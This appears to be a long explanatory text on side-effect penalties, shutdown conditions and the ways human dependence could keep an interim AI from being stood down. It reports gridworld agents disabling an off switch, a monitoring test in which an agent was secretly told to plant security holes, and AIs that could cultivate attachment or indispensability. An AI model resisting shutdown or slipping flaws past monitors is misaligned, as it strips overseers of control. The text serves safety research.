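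Suppose an interim AI earns a reward each time it cures someone of a fatal disease. The patient would have died without the AI, so the penalty continues for as long as the patient lives. Once the AI has collected the reward, it has a reason to undo the cure.

The third baseline, stepwise inaction, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its most recent action. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes it, and gains nothing by reversing the change later. To catch delayed effects, the designers simulate inaction from both the actual state and the baseline. If the agent has just put a vase on the belt, the vase breaks in the first simulation and survives in the second, so the agent is penalized immediately.

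This baseline is updated after each action, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to prevent harm that an earlier action has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open its front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it then closes it. After that first step, the default already includes the open door and the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to go back. Krakovna gives a more serious example in a LessWrong post under her forum name, Vika (2020), *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. A car that has accelerated will, by default, run a red light and hit a pedestrian, and the penalty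 gives it no reason to brake.

An interim AI with this baseline would take everything it had already built as given. It would be penalized once for each factory and each network of software agents, and would then have no reason to take them down, even if it could see that they would soon become permanent. But an AI may have to undo its own work before it can stand down.

So some offsetting is desirable. An interim AI should dismantle its vaccine factories when they are no longer needed, but it should not bring back the disease. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish these cases by whether the effect is part of the task or only a means to it. They suggest returning to the inaction baseline, which allows offsetting, and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done instead of once when it finishes. An AI rewarded for every day a patient is healthy would lose reward by undoing the cure.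 This approach depends heavily on the task reward. CEV exists because nobody knows how to write down what humanity wants, but a reward for patients staying healthy is much easier to write.

Doing nothing is also a poor reference point when it is itself dangerous. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving along a winding road and would crash if it let go of the wheel at any moment. The agent therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Likewise, once an AI runs a country's hospitals, its inaction would be a disaster, and almost any reorganisation looks harmless by comparison. A stepwise penalty could therefore weaken as people came to depend on the AI.

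Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, proposed a measure that needs no baseline, which avoids having to model a world in which the agent did nothing. They trained a function *h* to give higher values to states that tend to come later, such as states with more broken vases. The rise in *h* from one state to the next measures how irreversible the step was, and the rise for a hundred broken vases was about a hundred times the rise for one. But a penalty based on *h* applies to every irreversible step, whoever causes it, so an agent would again have a reason to stop the diner from eating. The function also depends on whose behaviour it is trained on. If that were a master of kintsugi, the Japanese art of mending pottery, *h* might be lower for states with more broken vases. Rahaman and colleagues therefore used random behaviour, which explores complicated worlds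 poorly.

### Results in the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines and measures in gridworlds, which are small simulated grids. Besides the sushi restaurant and the vase on the belt, they used a world in which a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing the box into a corner is quick, but the agent can never get it out. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer but leaves it movable. Even then, the agent can't restore the exact starting state, because after pushing the box back it ends up on the other side of the box.

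The agent was a tabular Q-learner, a simple program that stores an estimated value for every action in every state. It trained for 9,000 episodes with gradually less random exploration and for 1,000 more with none, and the results are averages over 20 runs. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world, 0.98 in the vase world and 0 in the box world. Relative reachability with the starting-state baseline lowered the sushi score from 0.8 to 0, so a badly chosen penalty can do harm that an agent without one mostly avoids.

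| Measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Insensitive to magnitude | Insensitive to magnitude; also offsets if delay counts | Insensitive to magnitude |
| Relative reachability | Interferes | Offsets, unless delay doesn't count and only losses do | None of the three failures |
| Attainable utility | Interferes | Offsets at least some of the time | None of the three failures |

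In the sushi world, the agent with the unreachability penalty avoided interference only by accident. It could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not influence its behavior.

The successful combinations were helped by tuning and by a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. The researchers tried eight values of *β* between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each world, and kept the one that performed best. Nobody could tune an interim AI this way, because they would need to know the verdict in advance. The table covers three kinds of failure that the researchers had thought of. It doesn't include the door problem, which they published in 2020 as a reason to prefer the ordinary inaction baseline.

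### Future tasks and the proof about interference

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argued that side effects matter because people may later want something else. If an agent breaks a vase, for example, nobody can later put flowers in it. Their method assumes that the agent will receive a second task after its current one, drawn at random from all possible goal states, and gives the agent a bonus for being able to complete that second task.

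Without a baseline this bonus makes the agent interfere, since it keeps more future tasks possible by taking the sushi from the diner. So the researchers added an imaginary second agent that follows the baseline policy, which usually means doing nothing. Let *N*ᵢ(*s*) be the number of steps from the real agent's state to goal *i*, and *N*ᵢ(*s*′) the number from the imaginary agent's state. The real agent's credit for the goal is

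$$V_i^*(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\right].$$

The slower of the two agents determines the credit. If doing nothing would leave the goal out of reach, the real agent earns no credit for keeping it within reach.

Krakovna and colleagues say an agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy would earn more bonus than the baseline policy when there is no task reward. They prove that no such policy exists in a deterministic world, where each action has one possible result. The real agent's credit for a goal is *γ* raised to the larger of two numbers, one of which is *N*ᵢ(*s*′). Because *γ* is below 1, that credit is at most *γ* to the power *N*ᵢ(*s*′), which is what an agent following the baseline policy gets. This holds for every goal at every step, so no policy can earn more bonus than the baseline. The method also creates the same incentives as relative reachability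 in such a world.

The proof doesn't extend to worlds with random events. Suppose someone walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should let this happen when it does, and otherwise leave the vase alone. To do so, it would have to compare its world with a world without it in which chance events turned out the same way, and the researchers don't know how to do this outside a simulator. An interim AI can't rerun a year of human history without itself, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

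In the experiments, exact calculation with a baseline produced no side effects and no interference in any world where it could run, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. When a neural network estimated the bonus instead, the agent caused about one side effect per episode on that puzzle, compared with three for an agent with no bonus. In the sushi world, interference using the estimated bonus was 0.05 per episode with the baseline and 0.64 without it. Because exact calculation needs so much memory, applying the method to an economy will require very rough approximations.

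### When the true goal arrives late

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) contains the closest formal model of waiting for a verdict. It describes a game in which a person knows the true reward function and the agent has only a probability distribution over the possible ones. The agent can't learn more until the person reveals the true function at some later step, and the problem is how it should act before then.

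Suppose the person reveals the truth with a fixed probability *p* at each step. Turner and colleagues proved that the agent does best by acting as though its reward were

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s)],$$

while discounting the future at (1 − *p*)*γ*. The first term is the average reward of the state over all the goals the person might have. The second is the average of the best score the agent could go on to achieve from that state once it knew which goal was the true one. The second term puts a price on keeping options open, and so does for a long sequence of actions what quasi-option value does for two periods. It also loses weight as the verdict recedes. If the truth will take almost for ever to arrive, the agent can do no better than to pursue the average reward.

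The researchers tested an AUP agent in two gridworlds where the person reveals the true goal after ten steps. Across 1,000 randomly generated goals, it beat an agent without the penalty 78% of the time in a world with a movable crate and 49% of the time in a world with a person walking around. They could not explain the difference.

In another test, more relevant to a stand-down, they scored both agents on the designers' intended goal of reaching a square without causing damage, and then on the exact opposite goal. The AUP agent led by 472 and 495 points on the intended goal in the two worlds, and trailed by only 2 and 20 on the opposite one. An agent that hasn't pushed the crate into the corner can still do so if that turns out to be what people want. In these very small worlds, the penalty left the agent able to carry out either of two contradictory verdicts.

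### Four verdicts and a power grid

The theorem weights each possible goal by its probability, whereas relative reachability weights every state equally. The choice of weighting matters a great deal when a verdict to stand down is improbable. The following example, which is not a published result, uses invented figures to show why.

Suppose an AI thinks there are four possible verdicts. It is considering dismantling a country's old power grid, which human engineers run, and replacing it with a better one that only the AI can operate. Without the old grid, people could not manage if the AI shut down, and human-run institutions could not take over.

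| Verdict | Probability | Reachable if the old grid stays | Reachable if the AI dismantles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.05 | Yes | No |
| Minimal help in emergencies | 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| Continued service | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| Human-run institutions | 0.20 | Yes | No |

If each verdict has the same weight, the AI loses two out of four, a loss of 0.5. If it weights them by probability, the loss is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. With *β* at 100, the penalties are 50 and 25, so the penalty would outweigh the benefit of a new grid worth 30 under equal weights but not under probability weights.

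The gap is wider for an action that blocks only shutdown, such as installing a system that restarts the AI whenever it stops. Equal weights give a penalty of 25, and probability weights give a penalty of 5. If the AI lowers its estimate of the chance of a shutdown verdict to 0.001, the weighted penalty falls to 0.1, and almost any benefit would outweigh it. As the theorem implies, an AI with correct probabilities should weight by them. But a penalty that relies on the AI's own probabilities is weakest when the AI most underestimates the chance of shutdown.

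Raising *β* is a clumsy remedy. A *β* of 500 would bring the weighted penalty for blocking shutdown back to 25, but the penalty for blocking continued service would then be 300. The AI would be penalized twelve times as heavily for blocking the verdict it already expects as for blocking the one that needs protection.

Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they depend on how the designers write the list. If they split continued service into ten versions, there are thirteen verdicts, and the penalty for dismantling the grid is 2/13, or about 0.15. The penalty for blocking shutdown alone is less than 0.08. Relative reachability in its original form has the same problem because it averages over all states of the world, and there may be vastly more states in which an AI is active than states in which it is gone.

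Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving states different weights and learning those weights from human feedback. For an interim AI, people could set a minimum weight for certain verdicts that the AI could not lower through its own estimates. With a minimum of 0.2, the weights in the example become 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the penalty for dismantling the grid is 0.4. The AI's growing confidence would then no longer weaken the protection for shutdown. People could not set a minimum for every conceivable verdict, because hundreds of minimum weights would add up until the AI could do nothing. They would have to choose a few, and a verdict to stand down is an obvious choice because a confident AI will neglect it without special protection. A stricter designer could rank keeping protected verdicts possible above the task, so that no amount of task reward makes up for losing one.

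The table also treats reachability as all or nothing. Suppose instead that people could rebuild the old grid in ten years, and that each year of delay multiplies reachability by 0.9. Each of the two blocked verdicts then has a reachability of about 0.35, and the losses fall to 0.33 with equal weights and 0.16 with probability weights. This discount accounts for the time it takes to carry out a verdict but not for the suffering in the meantime. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that a state one step away counts as easy to reach even if the step is very costly. A shutdown that would leave millions of people without heating is therefore reachable by this measure, even though it isn't executable.

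### Whose options the measure protects

All these formulas define reachability as what the agent can reach with its own best policy. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticizes both the future-tasks method and AUP for protecting the agent's options and not those of the people its actions affect. In the power-grid example, an AI that could rebuild the old grid in a week would count almost no loss from dismantling it. The AI could rebuild the grid before retiring if it still worked properly and the verdict allowed it a week. But if people wanted it to stop at once, they would need to be able to rebuild the grid themselves.

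Distance makes the problem worse. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner pointed out that AUP would miss vases breaking on the other side of the planet, because the breakage would never affect the agent's own prospects. An AI in a data centre might destroy a village's ability to run its own water supply without changing the scores it could attain.

An agent that protects its own options may also prevent its own shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues also tested an agent that could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under both relative reachability and attainable utility when they penalised only lost options. Staying on gave the agent more options than the baseline did, and the penalty ignored gains. Agents left the switch alone when the penalty also covered gains, but such a penalty discourages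 useful changes too. The result depended on how shutdown worked in the simulation. The researchers did not see this result in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. In discussing their own theorem, Turner and colleagues similarly warn that an agent that wants to remain able to pursue many goals may stop people from correcting it.

The calculation for a stand-down should therefore use the policies available to people after the AI has gone. *From Emergence to Reversibility* comes closer to this because it counts only interventions that an authorised supervisor can make within a stated budget for responding. Estimating what people could do without the AI is harder than estimating what the AI could do, because it depends on people's skills, equipment and willingness to cooperate.

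### From gridworlds to working agents

Later work keeps the structure of the penalty and changes what goes into it. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts *β* times a harm rate, which it measures against a reference action, and discusses choices such as surgery for patients in the early stages of a disease. The most developed recent version comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replace attainable utilities with scores from several overseers *q*ᵢ, which can be small language models, and compare each proposed action *a* with a cautious default *a*₀:

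$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|.$$

The agent picks the action with the highest *U*(*s*, *a*) − *λ*ₜΔ(*s*, *a*), where *U* is its own estimate of the action's usefulness. The weight *λ*ₜ plays the part of *β*, but it adjusts itself. After each action the system observes a loss *ℓ*ₜ between 0 and 1 and sets

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where *α* is the average loss the designers will tolerate and *η* sets how fast the weight changes. A harmful action makes the system more conservative, and a harmless one relaxes it slightly. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss can exceed *α* only by an amount that shrinks in proportion to the number of actions, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof requires the default action to be harmless.

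The test used 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each problem. It put the most work into one of them, and half the time it had secret instructions to plant a security hole in that patch. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed the patches, and each saw only four other files from the project. The default was the patch with the least work behind it.

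| Setting | Chosen patches with a planted hole | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system kept close to its targets but solved far fewer problems than the unrestricted agent. The unrestricted agent solved 17 percentage points more problems than the default agent, and the 5% target preserved only 2.3 points of that gain. The loss in performance was smaller in a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a set of games with human labels for unethical acts. There, a 10% target led to violations in 10.9% of steps, compared with 21.5% for an unrestricted agent, and the average score fell only from 54 to 49.

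An interim AI could use the panel of overseers, with some of them specialising in whether people would still be able to shut the AI down. It could not rely on the self-adjusting weight, because the weight rises after losses the system has seen, and the loss from blocking a stand-down becomes visible only when the verdict arrives. Overman and Bayati extend their guarantee to feedback that arrives up to *D* steps late, which adds *D*/(*t* + 1) to the bound after *t* + 1 actions. If all the feedback comes at the end, *D* is as long as the interim period, and the bound allows any rate of loss. They acknowledge that the method controls a long-run rate and suits extremely rare catastrophes less well. An AI may get only one verdict, so it could not average a 5% rate of blocking over many attempts.

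Other recent work examines how an agent could undo each action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) studies language-model agents that receive a new instruction mid-job, which is roughly the position of an AI when its verdict arrives. It sorts their actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those the agent can compensate for only with some loss, and those with no remedy. A better model or plan does not make a given action easier to undo, so the designers have to provide different tools or postpone the irreversible steps. If 98% of the actions in a job are reversible, an agent that takes 1,000 of them should expect at least 20 that it cannot undo without loss. *POLAR* (2026) replaces the classes with a graded score and describes an existing system in which an undo agent records executed actions so that it can reverse them.

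An interim AI could keep such a record from its first day, and people could inspect it without knowing anything about the AI's beliefs. But the classes describe single actions. An AI might take over a town's deliveries through ten thousand contracts, each of which it could cancel in a minute. If the local drivers have since sold their trucks and found other work, cancelling all the contracts at once would leave the town without food, even though each contract is recorded as reversible.

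## Dependence that makes shutdown harmful

Once a town's drivers have sold their trucks, the town can still switch off the AI that runs its deliveries, but will then run short of food. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) sets out the properties an AI needs for people to control whether it keeps running, one of which addresses this kind of dependence.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In the model, the AI makes a first decision, which can stand for everything it has done so far. A person then gives an instruction *H*, where *H* = 0 is a request to shut down. The AI makes a second decision, and *S* = 0 means that it and any subagents it created have stopped. The person's utility *U* measures how well things turn out. Unlike in the off-switch game, the value of stopping depends on the AI's first decision.

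An AI with policy *π* is obedient if a request to shut down always works:

$$P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1.$$

The "do" means that the formula imposes the request from outside, so it also covers requests that the person would never make in practice.

A person is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect stopping to be better than continuing:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^H] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid \mathrm{pa}^H] \;\Rightarrow\; H = 0.$$

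Here pa*ᴴ* is the information the person has, and *U* with the subscript *S* = 0 is the utility if the AI stopped. Someone who requests shutdown more often than necessary still counts as vigilant. The AI should not undermine the person's vigilance, for instance by hiding its plans.

An AI can meet both conditions and still run forever if stopping it becomes worse than letting it continue. The vigilant person then has no reason to ask it to stop, even though it would obey. This can happen without the AI lying, resisting or planning it. If the AI takes over one job after another because it does each of them better, people may end up unable to manage without it.

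Carey and Everitt close this loophole with a third condition, caution:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0.$$

Carey and Everitt prove that an AI gives the person an expected utility of at least zero if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. Zero is a neutral level of utility, which designers can set at the minimum they consider acceptable. Whenever stopping is better, the vigilant person asks for it and the obedient AI stops. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as stopping. On average, the person therefore does at least as well as if the AI always stopped, and caution means that always stopping would give an expected utility of at least zero.

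Suppose an AI runs a power network badly, with a utility of −2. The overseer's best choice depends on whether human engineers could still run the network by hand.

| | Manual control dismantled | Manual control kept |
|---|---|---|
| Utility if the AI continues | −2 | −2 |
| Utility if the AI stops | −10 | 0 |
| Vigilant overseer's choice | Let it run | Shut it down |
| Result | −2 | 0 |

In both cases the off switch works and the overseer makes the right choice, but without manual control, people still have to keep a bad AI.

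Non-obstruction, a weaker standard, would not rule out this problem. An AI is non-obstructive if people do at least as well with it as they would by shutting it down, and would still do so if their values and instructions changed. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI meets this standard, for all changes that leave the person vigilant, exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance, so it doesn't have to be cautious. In the table, once manual control has been dismantled, leaving the AI running (−2) is still better than shutting it down (−10).

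Two older designs don't produce caution either. Utility indifference gives the AI a compensating reward for being told to stop, so that it neither seeks nor avoids the instruction. Causal indifference makes it prepare for a shutdown request without trying to influence whether one comes. Carey and Everitt could derive their full set of properties from these designs only by assuming that either all policies or the best ones are cautious. Their own algorithm maximises the task reward with obedience, vigilance and caution as fixed constraints.

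### What caution leaves unsettled

Carey and Everitt themselves point out a difficulty with this algorithm. Its formulas for vigilance and caution contain the person's true utility function. If designers had that function, they could build an AI to maximise it and would need instructions much less. The problem is worse for an initial dynamic, which would have to be cautious before it knew what people value.

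Attainable utility preservation and the future-tasks method have been suggested as substitutes, but they protect the agent's options rather than people's welfare. A cruder substitute may suit an interim AI better. People could agree before any verdict that water, food, heating and hospitals must keep running if the AI stops, and engineers could check whether these services would. Such a list would miss less tangible harms, such as losing a companion.

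The formula also averages over all situations. Suppose stopping the AI would leave people at +5 in nine situations out of ten and at −40 in the tenth. The average is 0.5, so the AI counts as cautious. If the tenth situation is the one in which people want it gone, the guarantee does nothing for them when they need it. A condition suited to a verdict to stand down would take the average only over the situations in which that verdict arrives:

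$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid \text{verdict to stand down}] \ge 0.$$

This requirement is stricter in the example, but also harder to check, because nobody knows in advance what conditions will be when a verdict to stand down arrives. A designer who can't tell the possible situations apart would have to keep the harm from shutdown tolerable in nearly all of them.

### Losing the skills to take over

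People who hand a task to a machine may get worse at doing it themselves. Some of the most direct evidence comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the AI was active on some days and off on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of unassisted examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from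 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The two periods differed in other ways, though. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the groups probably remain. She also notes the study has no figures for how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which could affect how much they find.

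Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the AI's apparent benefit in earlier trials may come from doctors doing worse without it after they had been exposed to it. The figures would look much the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were busier.

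A Norwegian trial came closer to the conditions of a stand-down because it withdrew the AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

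| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The adjusted figure in the Polish study was 0.69, below that range. So the Norwegian result is evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one, but the Norwegian doctors could still have lost some skill, and the two studies counted different growths. The result for inexperienced doctors is less certain because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

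Other work gives little support for a general loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats another colonoscopy study as reassuring.

These studies followed trained doctors who went on examining patients. An interim AI could cause a different kind of loss by doing all of a job, so that nobody trains for it any more. Suppose a country has 1,000 engineers who can run its power network by hand, it needs at least 500, and 4% of those remaining leave the profession each year. If nobody replaces them, the country falls below 500 after 17 years, even if the remaining engineers have forgotten nothing. The country can train more as long as some of them can still teach, but after that people would have to relearn the work from manuals and by trial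 and error.

### Dismantled alternatives and growing needs

Even engineers who know how to run a power network by hand can't do so if its control rooms have closed and the firms that made the spare parts have shut down. The alternatives to the AI can disappear without the AI destroying anything, because each closure may be sensible by itself. Owners have little reason to pay for a second control system that stands idle for ten years.

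Even a perfectly maintained backup can become inadequate if demand outgrows it. Suppose engineers can supply 100 units of electricity by hand, which is all the country uses when the AI takes over the supply. The AI makes electricity cheap, people buy electric heating and cars, and demand grows by 5% a year. After 14 years the country uses about 198 units, and the backup covers only about half of that.

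Solar geoengineering could create a dependence that grows in this way, and climate researchers have studied it. It would offset global warming by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example by spraying sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. If the spraying stopped suddenly, the warming it had held back would return much faster than it would have built up without the spraying. Researchers call this termination shock. Suppose greenhouse gases would warm the planet by 0.2 °C per decade, and the programme cancels all of it. Stopping after one decade would bring back 0.2 °C, and stopping after five would bring back 1 °C. The longer the programme succeeds, the harder it becomes to stop, unless people cut emissions in the meantime.

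Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, argued that earlier work had overstated the danger. They thought the programme should survive "all but the most extreme catastrophes" if a few powerful countries ran it by agreement and kept backup equipment. Those countries would also have a strong motive to prevent a shock. According to *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, a book chapter on geoengineering and catastrophic risk, someone would have several months to restart the spraying.

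*Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* objects that this optimism overlooks the possible effects of very fast warming, including irreversible changes in the Earth system. It also says that geoengineering is a temporary supplement, so people can phase it out safely only if they succeed in cutting emissions. Nobody has run a programme on this scale, and both sides rely on models and judgment.

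Parker and Irvine's remedy works by making the programme hard to stop. They note that one party cannot end it alone if many others can keep it going. This helps if the danger is an accidental stop. But if many governments could each restart an AI that humanity wanted to retire, the same arrangement would prevent the verdict from being carried out. Spare copies of the AI likewise protect against a breakdown but make a stand-down harder. For a stand-down, the backup has to supply the electricity or the food without the AI.

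### Attachment

People may also resist losing an AI they have grown fond of, even if they could manage without it. The clearest large case so far is GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. People began protesting within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored it as an option within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from nine days that month. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion, about 13% described practical dependence, such as work processes built around it, and 6.3% expressed both. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected similar comments in Japanese and English, including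 one from a Japanese user who had cried all morning.

The posts show that some people were strongly attached, but they don't show how many. They came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are the most likely to be upset. Lai also notes that users write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It said it had since adjusted newer models in response to this feedback, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many had once relied on the model, since ChatGPT had switched everyone to a new default months earlier.

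The protest therefore delayed the retirement by 190 days but did not prevent it. Eight months after the retirement, some supporters were still asking OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

GPT-4o was also an easy case, because its users got another chatbot in its place. Even so, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), which studied 61,846 posts from eight months of the campaign, concluded that a newer model does not necessarily replace the old one for its users. After a verdict to stand down, there may be no newer model, and an AI that had helped to raise people's children might have far more devoted defenders.

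When people are attached to an AI, their grief at losing it is a real harm that lowers the utility of stopping, and a cautious AI would have to take it into account. Attachment can also make people less vigilant, because someone who loves a companion may not ask it to stop even when stopping would be better. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional warmth can lead its users to oppose its retirement. An AI that cultivated affection to create this opposition would fail Carey and Everitt's second condition, but one that was merely good company might cause the same resistance without breaking any rule against manipulation. Whether affection could also change what people would want on reflection is a separate problem.

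### Why farming and medicine are different

People already depend on things they could not give up. Most of humanity would starve without farming, and many patients would die without modern medicine. Few people regret this dependence or think their ancestors should have kept the option of living without crops. On this view, an AI that people can't do without may simply be a very useful one.

The objection is right that dependence isn't harmful in itself, and a cautious AI can create a good deal of it. Suppose people were at 0 before the AI arrived, reach +20 with its help, and would fall to +3 if it left. They would lose 17 by shutting it down, and would probably hate doing so, but the AI still meets the condition for caution because shutdown would not leave them below the neutral level.

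Farming also differs from an AI in who keeps it going. Hundreds of millions of farmers grow the world's food. They can change their methods, teach their children and replace a seed supplier, and no single decision ends farming everywhere. An AI that breeds a better wheat and gives farmers the seed adds to this kind of dependence, because people come to rely on the wheat but can keep growing it after the AI is gone. They would depend on the AI itself if it ran the farms and nobody else knew how.

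Some medical dependence is closer to the difficult case. A patient who needs a daily drug is safer if several companies make it than if only one does. If the only maker turned out to be harming its patients in some other way, they would have to put up with the harm or go without the drug. An overseer whose engineers can no longer run the power network faces a similar choice.

Humanity is also unlikely to decide, after long reflection, to give up farming, but an initial dynamic exists partly to find out whether humanity wants it. Depending on something does no harm while nobody wants to give it up, but becomes harmful when giving it up is one of the options under consideration. This is a reason to be more careful with an interim AI than people were with the plough, though not a reason to refuse every benefit that people might miss.

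### Exits that take longer and exits that close

Some dependence only makes an exit slower. People can take back what they need while the AI keeps working for them, and it leaves when they are ready. The time this takes is the wind-down time. Suppose an AI runs essential services in twelve cities and people can take over three cities a year. The wind-down takes four years. If the AI takes on one more city each year in the meantime, it takes six. If it takes on three, it never ends. With *B* cities to take back, *r* recovered a year and *g* added a year, the wind-down time is

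$$T = \frac{B}{r - g},$$

as long as *r* is greater than *g*. The first step in any wind-down is therefore to stop adding new dependence. An AI that went on improving its services during its last years, with the best intentions, could prevent itself from leaving.

Other kinds of dependence leave no safe way to shut the AI down. There may be more people than human-run farms could feed, or nobody left who could teach the work. The new equipment might need an AI of the same kind to run it. In these cases, more time doesn't help unless people also find a different way to live or another source of supply. Shutdown can also remain unsafe if the dependence renews itself faster than people can reduce it, as with the city count that never falls.

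Whether people should wind an AI down slowly or stop it at once depends on how much harm it does while they prepare. Suppose the AI runs the power network badly and does 2 units of harm a year, stopping it without preparation does 10 units once, and engineers need three years to restore manual control. A wind-down then does 6 units of harm in total, which is better than stopping at once. If restoring manual control took six years, the wind-down would do 12 units, and stopping at once would be better. With a dangerous AI that did 20 units of harm a year, even a one-year wind-down would be worse than stopping at once.

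The same dependence on an AI can be tolerable or ruinous, depending on the reason for the verdict. If humanity decides it would rather run its own affairs, and the AI is honest and competent, a ten-year handover may be acceptable. If the verdict is to stop because the AI is doing serious harm, or because nobody can trust it any longer, people can't rely on it to manage the handover, so they need to be able to get by without it from the day it stops.

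### Keeping the exit open

The most direct remedy is to keep people and equipment that can do the work without the AI. In the power-network example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI runs the network badly. A working manual system saves 2 in that case, because the overseer can shut the AI down instead of putting up with it, so the system is worth 0.2 on average. Suppose there is also a separate 5% chance that the AI breaks down by itself. The manual system saves 10 in that case, which adds 0.5 to its average value. Most of the backup's value in this example comes from breakdowns, so even people who think a stand-down very unlikely have a reason to pay for it.

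But the backup has to keep pace with what people need. Engineers who could supply the whole country when the AI took over may later be able to supply only half of it. People can build up the backup, limit the growth in demand, or keep enough supply for hospitals and heating and accept losing the rest. The last option costs the least and may be enough to keep the result of a shutdown above the neutral level.

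People can test whether a backup works through practice outages, in which they switch the AI off for a time and run things themselves. These outages also give direct evidence of caution, which designers otherwise can't calculate without knowing what people value. The withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025 was somewhat like an unplanned outage. OpenAI wrote afterwards that it had learned more about how people used the model day to day, and it changed its newer models in response before retiring GPT-4o permanently.

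Practice outages are less certain to preserve skills. The Polish doctors in effect had them regularly, since they did just under half of their examinations without the AI after it arrived. If the drop in their results was a loss of skill, regular unassisted work didn't prevent it. Short outages can also be misleading. A week-long test won't detect a shortage that begins when the spare parts run out in the third month, just as a brief pause in geoengineering would reveal little about the warming that follows the buffer period. If the AI knows the date of the outage, it can fill the warehouses beforehand, which makes the outage look easier than a real stand-down would be.

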